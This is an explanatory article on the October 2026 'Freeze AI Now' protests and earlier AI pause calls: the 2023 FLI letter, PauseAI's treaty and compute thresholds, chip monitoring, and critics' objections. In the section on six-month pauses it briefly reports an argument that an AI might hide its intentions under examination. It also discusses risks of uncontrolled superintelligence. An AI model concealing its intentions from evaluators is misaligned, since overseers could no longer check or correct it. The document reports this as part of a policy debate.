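# The demands of the October 2026 US "Freeze AI Now" protests and earlier calls to pause AI

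## What a call to pause AI has to specify

The "Freeze AI Now" protests were a day of walkouts and rallies on October 20, 2026, across about 50 US cities and college campuses. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched two months earlier, organised them. The protesters wanted a freeze on AI development until Congress regulates AI, the public has a say over its use, and ordinary people share in its economic benefits. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) described the demand as a pause during which the public and Congress could set guardrails. An invitation to a planning workshop at MIT, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), worded it as a pause "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits".

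Campaigners had been asking for some kind of halt since at least March 2023, when an open letter proposed one lasting six months. In most of these calls, a pause means a temporary stop to some part of AI development, usually the training of more capable models. The October protesters called for a "freeze", a word they took from the 1980s campaign against nuclear weapons. Both terms are vague without further details, and those details depend on how companies make AI models.

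### Training and deployment

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build one by running a huge amount of text, and often images and computer code, through a neural network, which is a mathematical function with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and a program measures how far off the prediction was, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After trillions of fragments, the network can write, translate and program. In a further stage, the network answers questions or attempts tasks, people or other programs grade the results, and more small adjustments make the well-graded behaviour more likely.

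This whole computation, called the training run, can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and nobody can predict exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

Deployment comes after training. The company tests the model, copies it onto many servers and lets customers use it. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. A company can also deploy a model only to its own staff, in which case outsiders may not know it exists.

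Most calls for a pause aim at training runs and leave existing products alone. New capabilities, and the dangers that come with them, arise mainly from training, whereas a model already on sale has at least a track record. Training is also easier to police because few companies can afford a frontier run and the data centres involved are large and use a lot of electricity, while finished models sit on servers all over the world and some are free for anyone to download. Demanding that companies switch off tools people use at work every day would also create a lot of political opposition. In March 2026, the protest group Stop the AI Race marched on three companies' San Francisco offices to demand a temporary halt to the development of frontier systems (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

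A training pause, however, does nothing about harm from the models people already have. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that one student who walked out at SUNY Purchase, a college north of New York City, worried about AI replacing coding and other entry-level jobs. Another complained that people can no longer write a basic essay without it. Models already on sale can write code and essays, and they would stay on sale under a training pause.

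### What a compute threshold measures

A rule against large training runs needs a definition of "large". The usual one is a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that a training run can use before the rule applies.

Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb: six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments, or tokens, that the network processes in training. The six comes from about two operations per parameter when the network makes a prediction and about four more when the program works out the correction. Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

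6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take roughly 4,750 years to do this, and 20,000 such chips would take about 87 days.

Whether a rule applies to the model depends on the rule's compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which includes this one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, so this model would not have met its threshold.

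The number of operations used in training is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Better methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models over time. The count also leaves out the computation a finished model uses to work longer on a hard problem.

### Six questions

Six questions bring out what any particular call would do:

1. What stops?
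2. Whom does the halt bind?
3. Who enforces it?
4. How long does it last?
5. What ends it?
6. What reasons do its supporters give?

The slogans used to call for a pause don't make clear what would have to stop. The platform on which Irreplaceable launched promises "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". It explains the slowdown as preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks, meaning risks of extreme catastrophe, up to human extinction. Read literally, that would ban one class of system and let all other development continue at full speed. For October, the organisation used the word "freeze". Its walkout page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. A company could do that without cancelling any training runs.

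Who must obey a pause, and who enforces it, depends on the instrument used. A promise binds the companies that make it, a statute binds those within one country's jurisdiction, and a treaty binds the states that join. Stop the AI Race asked chief executives to promise publicly that each would pause if every other major lab did. Sloan, a supporter who had joined the protest, praised it in *Stop AI march*, a July 2026 post, for having an actual objective that could conceivably be met. The condition means that no company has to stop alone, but also that a single refusal prevents the pause from starting. Michael Trazzi, speaking for the group, told Campbell that enforcement could follow once everyone had agreed, which leaves open who would inspect the data centres.

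Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), published before the October protests, described their demand as a national freeze. US officials argue against any slowdown because, in Common Dreams' summary, it would give adversaries such as China an advantage. The nuclear freeze campaign had an answer to the equivalent worry, because it asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together. Irreplaceable takes that campaign as its model and recalls the million people who filled Central Park on June 12, 1982. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, an essay in *The Nation* a month before the walkout, also looked to the nuclear movement for lessons on taming AI. The parallel is weaker if only one side freezes. Vermont's senator, Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, argues that a superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans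 at essentially all cognitive tasks) that escaped control would be humanity's problem, whichever country built it. That gives Beijing and Washington a shared motive to stop, but no way to check that the other has stopped.

If a pause has a fixed term, such as six months, its length also determines when it ends, whether or not anyone has learned anything by then. Other calls set a condition that must be met before the pause lifts, so its length depends on how demanding the condition is. A "plan" of the kind in the MIT invitation might take a few months to write, but an act of Congress could take much longer. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* foresees pushing federal legislation in the first hundred days of a new presidency in 2029, with binding rules in place by January 1, 2030. A freeze that began on the day of the walkout and waited for those rules would last more than three years. Somebody also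 has to judge whether the condition has been met, which is harder for "a say" for the public than for a bill becoming law, because the public can have more or less of a say.

The reasons for a pause matter because they show whether the proposed halt would address the harm. Irreplaceable quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Anyone worried mainly about that risk should want to stop the training of the most capable models but need not object to a chatbot that drafts emails. But the same page also accuses AI companies of destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities, and KQED reported that some protesters outside OpenAI's office carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Data centres run finished models as well as training new ones, so a halt to training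 would at best partly address the complaint about water.

### Two calls for a "pause"

Suppose two groups, one of software engineers and one of office workers, march on the same morning behind banners that read "Pause AI".

| | The engineers' call | The office workers' call |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Sales of new AI products for office work |
| Whom it binds | Five companies that sign a pledge | Every company selling in the United States |
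| Who enforces it | An auditor whom the five companies hire | The Department of Labor, with fines |
| How long it lasts | Six months | No fixed term |
| What ends it | The calendar | A federal law guaranteeing pay and retraining after AI layoffs |
| Reasons | Safety tests lag behind the models | Job losses |

The engineers' pause forbids any of the five companies from training a giant model, even one it keeps in-house, but lets it sell last year's model to automate bookkeeping. The office workers' pause allows the first and forbids the second. All the marchers would still say yes if a pollster asked whether they supported a pause on AI.

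### The other "AI moratorium"

In US politics in 2025 and 2026, "AI moratorium" often meant a pause on state regulation of AI, which is nearly the opposite of a pause on AI development. A proposal in the "One Big Beautiful" budget bill of 2025 would have banned states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) announced one petition against it. Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025) covered another, whose organisers objected to "a moratorium on AI policymaking". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal that July, but in September Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium on state AI laws, Common Dreams reported.

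Like "moratorium", the word "freeze" can apply to either AI development or AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* criticised legislation that would "freeze state and local AI laws". (Preemption means a federal law overriding state ones.) Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, helped to organise that petition and was also a partner in the October walkout. Its opposition to one AI freeze and support for another were consistent, because it wanted more rules for AI companies in both cases. The important distinction is whether a moratorium stops companies from developing AI or stops legislators from regulating it while development continues.

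### The calls in order of date

- March 2023: an open letter asks AI labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest.
- May 2023: the campaign group PauseAI begins to call for a pause under an international treaty.
- October 2025: a public statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support.
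- March 2026: *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), with PauseAI and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute among its endorsers, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.
- March 21, 2026: Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco for a conditional pause by the leading companies.
- August 2026: Irreplaceable launches with its demand for a say, a stake and a slowdown.
- September 3, 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.
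- October 20, 2026: protesters in about 50 US cities and campuses call for a freeze on AI development.

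## March 2023: the open letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. The institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, dated the letter March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. On March 31 it answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said its staff had written the text in consultation with several heads of nonprofits and with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. The other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

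### The terms of the pause

The central demand was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Companies could keep selling GPT-4 and weaker systems, and could continue their research, which the institute wanted them to redirect towards making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

It was hard to tell which systems counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised this objection, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute replied that a pause could apply to training runs above a compute threshold. But the letter gave no threshold, and OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 had used, so a rival planning a new run that spring could only have guessed the limit.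 The institute's follow-up paper in April, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), had to rely on an outside estimate that GPT-4 had used about eight times as much computation as the next largest model.

The letter asked for a pause of at least six months and did not specify what would end it after that. The institute described a pause "for 6 months" in its FAQs, but in its April paper it described one lasting until the labs had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe. The first would have ended in September 2023, while the second could have lasted for years.

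The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". It did not list the actors or explain how to verify that a company had stopped. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The letter did not specify how long to wait before turning to governments, which governments should act, or under what law.

The letter asked the labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols together, with outside experts auditing how the labs applied them. A system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and a very high bar for a technology whose makers can't predict what a new model will do. A footnote cites as precedent the OECD's AI principles, under which systems must not "pose unreasonable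 safety risk". That test is weaker because it allows reasonable risks.

### The policy requests

Alongside the pause, the institute asked AI developers to work with policymakers on seven measures, none of which was a condition for resuming training. The April paper turned most of them into detailed recommendations.

| The letter, March 2023 | *Policymaking in the Pause*, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Regulators dedicated to AI | National agencies with power to demand impact assessments and act on the risks they find |
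| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Access to large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment |
| Ways to tell real media from synthetic and to trace leaked models | Standards for identifying AI-generated content; mandatory watermarks in models |
| Auditing and certification | Certification by independent auditors before high-risk systems go into use |
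| Liability for harm | Strict liability for makers of general-purpose systems, who would pay even if they were not at fault |
| Public funding for technical safety research | More of it, including at least a quarter of the resources of any national AI lab |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No equivalent |

The recommendation on computing power comes closest to a way to enforce a pause. Governments would monitor data centres, sellers of chips and cloud computing would verify their customers' identities, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. However, the institute proposed all this as permanent regulation, and much of it did not exist in 2023.

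### Jobs and "unelected tech leaders"

The letter already contained the October 2026 protesters' concerns about work and democratic control. In a series of rhetorical questions, the institute asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The other questions were about propaganda, machines that might replace humans, and losing control of civilisation. The institute added, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." The last of the seven policy requests was for well-funded institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption AI would cause, "especially to democracy".

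These were reasons for a pause, but they didn't determine when it would end. If the labs had agreed on protocols by September 2023, they could have resumed training without any law on layoffs or any public vote. The labs were to write the protocols with outside experts, and the public had no part in it. The tech leaders whom the institute didn't want making the decisions would therefore have helped to write the rules.

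One sentence could be read more broadly, to include effects on employment. The institute wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive", but it didn't explain who "we" were or how they would become confident.

In the introduction to its April paper, the Future of Life Institute also warned that advanced systems could destabilise labour markets and concentrate enormous power in "a small number of unelected corporations", but again none of the paper's recommendations dealt with jobs or wages. The closest was for the new agencies to audit how AI companies affect people's rights and wellbeing.

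### Who signed

More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on March 29. The institute counted 27,565 signatures on May 5 and now lists 31,810. Besides Bengio and Russell, the prominent names on a May 2023 copy of the letter include:

- Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018
- Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple
- the historian Yuval Noah Harari
- the physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who both won Nobel prizes the following year
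- Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, which makes image generators
- three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab

The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some of the early signatures were false, including those of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. The institute blamed people who had shared the letter on social media before its release, and began checking new signatures. Musk's involvement also drew suspicion because the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, denied to Reuters that the campaign was an attempt to hold OpenAI back.

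Not everyone who signed the letter wanted a pause. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, a student and a recent graduate of MIT, questioned 37 signatories and summarised their answers for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Many had neither expected nor advocated a pause, and for many, existential risk was not the main concern. They had signed to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, to hurry regulators, or to get the public's attention. All of them worried about how many jobs AI would displace and how quickly, and some objected to a small, homogeneous group designing systems for the whole world. Thirty-seven people can't represent more than 30,000 signatories, but their answers suggest that the letter had much broader support than its central demand did.

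### The six months that followed

No leading lab announced a pause. On May 30 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The same day, the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

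Some of what the companies did was consistent with the letter. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, although he didn't offer this as a commitment. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, but neither was more powerful than GPT-4, so the pause would have allowed both. Google most clearly did what the signatories had asked labs not to do. It announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December as a rival to GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

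Governments did not impose a moratorium either. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed what happened instead: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls in which Americans preferred a slowdown. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, said there that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded, and that he was delighted with the result. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

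The Future of Life Institute has since changed what it asks for. Its October 2025 statement on superintelligence dropped the fixed period and made scientific consensus and public support the conditions for going ahead. In February 2026, Tegmark returned to the question of who decides, in a comment on an ultimatum from the US Department of War. He argued that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal ..." and that lawmakers should write the limits into law. That September, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. The institute welcomed their calls for "pacing" but wanted practical solutions.

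Employees of leading AI companies also chose the word "pacing" for their own open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits some of the letter's support to its avoiding the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". People could sign if they wanted to be able to slow development later, even if they saw no need to do so yet.

### The objection that a pause distracts from present harms

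Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, covered the biases and environmental costs of large language models. The institute listed it among the research showing that AI could pose profound risks to society. On March 31 the four responded in a statement published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They argued that the harms are "real and present" and come from people and corporations that deploy automated systems.

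In the extracts PC Gamer printed, they described three kinds of harm: companies exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, a flood of synthetic media, and power becoming concentrated in a few hands. They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", a passage that also appears in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

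The four also rejected the idea that speed was the main thing to decide. They wrote that the race to build larger models is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". It results from decisions that companies make for profit. A pause delays those decisions but leaves the same people making them. The four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. That focus would affect companies already selling AI products, while the institute's pause would not have affected those products.

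Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related criticism in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted that misinformation, safety and effects on labour were real risks, but thought the letter misdescribed each one.

The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It called discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and environmental harm serious problems, and cited its support for the EU's AI Act and other measures against them.

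Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. In all three experiments, participants thought immediate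 harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence about how individual readers react to a few headlines, but it can't show whether legislators, funders and journalists spend too much of their limited time on extinction, which is closer to what the critics feared. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats that question as open.

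The critics argue that warnings of extinction feed hype and investment, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation. It suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

Bender still rejects the terms of the debate, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the phrase "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies.

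### The objection that six months is too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superhuman AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In his *TIME* essay of March 29, 2023, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, he argued that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI care about people, and that anyone who builds one without knowing how will most likely kill everyone on Earth. Researchers, he argued, could not learn from that mistake and try again. He expected the necessary research to take decades, so he did not think a few months spent writing protocols would change the outcome.

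Yudkowsky instead called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computation allowed in any training run, lowering the cap as methods improved. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

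People who thought Yudkowsky far too pessimistic also doubted that a six-month pause would achieve much. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued against the pause in *Time to push back on AI pessimism*. He said it would slow valuable innovations and do little good, given that general AI would take decades to reach.

In its FAQs, the institute conceded that the measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but in the April paper it argued that a pause would at least "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations. It could also point out that the letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months. A pause that waited for protocols that made systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt would continue if nobody could write them.

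Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and critic of long pauses, based an objection on this reading. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he doubted that companies could meet a strict requirement to prove safety even in decades, because an AI might hide its intentions under close examination. No lab has met that standard in the three and a half years since the letter. Researchers might have made faster progress during a pause, but it is hard to believe they would have met it by September 2023.

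So the letter asked for either a short pause, which would probably have ended with the safety problem unsolved, or an open-ended pause that was called a six-month one. The institute relied on the pause being short in at least one of its arguments, because it answered worries about rival countries by saying that six months was too little time for them to catch up.

### The objection that a pause stores up computing power

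Some critics argued that a pause could make AI development more dangerous once it ended. Companies build better models partly by finding better methods and partly by using more and better chips. Scott Alexander wrote in his essay *Pause For Thought* that a pause on training might slow progress on methods a little but would not slow progress on chips at all. Companies would have more computing power at the end of the pause than at the start, and they would all begin using it at once. Critics call this unused computing power a compute overhang.

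Suppose that the largest training run a company can afford doubles every six months, and stands at 2 × 10²⁵ operations when the pause begins. After a six-month pause, companies would go straight to 4 × 10²⁵, skipping the intermediate models that they would otherwise have trained and researchers could have studied. After a two-year pause, the figure would have doubled four times, to 3.2 × 10²⁶, so the first new model could use 16 times as much computation as the last old one. The doubling after a six-month pause would be small compared with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which happened without a pause. The institute estimated in its April paper that GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3.

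Barnett therefore expected a longer pause to have a larger effect. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a sudden jump could give one or a few AIs immense power. She also expected safety research to suffer during the pause, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4.

The calculation assumes that companies would keep buying chips as fast as before. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes this, arguing that a pause would also reduce research, investment in infrastructure and the number of people entering the field, each of which would hold companies back afterwards. The size of this effect probably depends on what investors expect. A company that knows it can resume training in September has good reason to keep buying chips in June, while one facing an indefinite ban has much less. A six-month pause was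 therefore the kind least likely to reduce chip purchases, but it was also too short for companies to accumulate many extra chips.

There is little historical evidence for a large rebound. For *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress. He was looking for cases where something external stopped progress, which then quickly caught up with the old trend because better inputs had become available in the meantime. The closest he found was the land speed record. However, few of those technologies depended on a single input as heavily as AI depends on computing power.

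The software engineer Robert O'Callahan (2023) supported the pause and thought that a jump, even if it occurred, was unlikely to outweigh the pause's benefits. He also thought that mass unemployment and other social and economic problems were together reason enough to slow down AI, whatever one believed about extinction.

Governments could also limit the jump by controlling how a pause ended. The institute proposed making access to large amounts of computing power depend on a risk assessment. Under that rule, a company that had stockpiled new chips could not have used them all on the first day. The letter did not make such a rule a condition of resuming training.

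## From May 2023: PauseAI's demand for a treaty-backed pause

The March 2023 letter left open who would enforce a pause and what would end it. PauseAI, a campaign group that started two months later, wants an international agency to enforce a pause under a treaty until AI is both safe and under democratic control. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks from AI. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) traced the group's name to the letter and reported that the Future of Life Institute had become its largest funder.

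PauseAI is still small. By mid-2026 it had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes. Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer, is chief executive of PauseAI Global, the Dutch foundation that coordinates the national chapters. Chapters run their own campaigns but must follow a common charter, and the foundation can withdraw their right to use the name.

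PauseAI US, a separate organisation in San Francisco directed by Holly Elmore, makes nearly the same demand. It calls for a pause on frontier development "until it is safe to proceed". It also lobbies for federal and state safeguards, according to a recruitment notice, *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*.

In 2026 PauseAI announced that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, because it objected to attacks on the character of people whom the movement needed to win over. Several commenters on the announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, thought it absurd to treat such criticism as a breach of nonviolence, while others thought the break overdue. The dispute did not concern the terms of the pause.

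### The treaty and the agency

PauseAI publishes its demands on a web page called the PauseAI Proposal. In the October 9, 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On February 4, 2025, PauseAI (2025) changed this to a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". PauseAI (2026) revised the page again in April 2026.

In 2024 PauseAI expected national leaders to agree on a treaty at a summit, and wanted every UN member state to sign it. By February 2025 it counted three AI safety summits, none of which had produced anything legally binding, and had concluded that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too easy to block. It called for a new, much faster process that would include the United States and China and prevent any single country from vetoing the result.

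Those requirements are in tension. If a treaty is useless without both the United States and China, either country can block it by refusing to join, whatever the voting rules. The February 2025 version offers no solution to this problem.

The treaty would set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the new agency's permission to train a model above a certain size, and again to release it. Before a release, testers would attack the model to find out what people could make it do, and the agency would refuse permission if they found dangerous capabilities. PauseAI warns that such tests are not enough by themselves, so it also wants control over training. The agency would also hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

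This covers more than the 2023 letter, which left models up to GPT-4's level alone.

### Which training runs would stop

PauseAI proposes two levels of control. Developers would need the agency's permission to train any model above a fairly low size, and the group gives 1 billion parameters as an example. Models that small can run on a phone, so the agency would have to rule on a great many harmless projects.

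At the upper level, the agency could allow training only if the developer could guarantee the model's safety. A general-purpose model would fall under this rule if it met any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters
- its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations
- its expected score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, is above 86%

Specialised systems, such as those that help doctors diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

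The limit of 10²⁵ operations also triggers extra duties under the EU's AI Act, but PauseAI would use it to stop training altogether. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the 2024 rule, which PauseAI described as covering systems "more powerful than GPT-4", would have covered GPT-4 too.

The exam score came in with the 2025 version, and it matters because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training computation, that comes to:

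6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of PauseAI's limit, and the model is also below the parameter limit. But it scored about 88% on MMLU, so the exam score alone would have brought it under the ban. The exam limit is hard to apply because the agency has to decide before training starts, when there is no model to test. A developer who wants permission also has an incentive to predict a low score.

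### Monitoring chips and data centres

PauseAI argues that a treaty could work because so few companies make the hardware. As its *Theory of Change* explains, Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factories, then track each sale to learn which data centres have enough for a frontier training run.

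They would still have to find out what those data centres were doing. PauseAI lists several methods: chips that report their own location and use, monitoring of electricity consumption, inspections of data centres and AI companies, financial intelligence, and rewards for whistleblowers. It does not explain how to combine them, but some combination would be necessary. An electricity meter can show that 20,000 chips are running at full capacity, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An inspector would need records from the chips or access to the building to find that out.

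Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a more detailed treaty. In MIRI's *Summary*, a technical body tracks chips and verifies how their owners use them, and its head can change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days. A council oversees this body, with only the United States and China as its first members, and acts only by unanimous agreement. This gives both countries the veto that PauseAI wants to avoid, probably because neither would sign otherwise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that better AI methods could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist.

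PauseAI expects monitoring to become harder as training gets cheaper. It thinks someone could eventually train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer, and nobody could then find the dangerous runs by looking for big data centres. In that case, it suggests restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting improvements in computer hardware. These restrictions would be far more intrusive than halting a few giant training runs, because they would apply to academic papers and to chips that people buy for other purposes.

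### What single countries could do first

According to the proposal, individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", above all the United States, or California alone. But PauseAI accepts that no country will pause for long while its rivals continue. Da Rui and Fournes went further in 2026, describing the demand as a binding treaty, "never a unilateral pause". The two positions are compatible only if a national pause is a brief first step.

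The proposal contains two other measures that a legislature could pass without a treaty. One would ban training AI on copyrighted material. Since most text on the web is under copyright, companies would have to license or discard much of their training data. The other would make developers liable for crimes people commit using their models.

PauseAI also describes a shortcut, which is to lobby Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the governments with power over them. It argues that if any one of these companies stopped work, the whole AI industry would have to pause. The Dutch government, for instance, could act on ASML alone. A stoppage would cut off the supply of new chips, but companies could keep training models on the chips they already had.

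### What would end the pause

The pause would last "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". Both conditions would have to be met, and PauseAI set no end date.

PauseAI words the safety condition in three ways. In that sentence, people have to know how to build safe systems; on the *About Us* page, they have to "prove" that development is safe; and under the treaty, they have to guarantee it. The guarantee is the hardest condition to meet, and the agency would presumably decide whether a developer had met it. PauseAI accepts that researchers may never solve the alignment problem of making an AI reliably do what people intend. "In that case, we should never allow training of such systems," it writes. The pause, which PauseAI has called "temporary" since 2025, could therefore be permanent.

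In the earlier versions, PauseAI was vague about democratic control. It argued that a superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country to control, but didn't say who should control it instead. In April 2026 it added that a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one. The coalition could also object to the instructions a developer gives the system or the values it instils. This would spread power among governments, some of which are not democracies, and the public would have a say only through its own government.

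### From catastrophic risk to an indefinite pause

The reasoning behind these demands has six steps:

1. AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence and may soon succeed.
2. Nobody knows how to keep such a system under control.
3. An uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, and there would be no second attempt.
4. A new method can make AI much more capable at any time, so nobody can tell beforehand which training run will be the dangerous one.
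5. Companies and countries will not stop for long while their competitors continue.
6. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn how to control a superintelligence.

Anyone who accepts all this has a reason to stop large training runs before the danger is visible. The pause would need a treaty because of competition, and it would end when a condition is met rather than on a set date because nobody knows how long the research will take.

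Critics most often reject the claim that the danger is near. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", as quoted in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. If AI that dangerous were decades away, a pause now would give up many benefits and prevent very little harm. This objection was common when PauseAI began, but it has lost force as models have improved.

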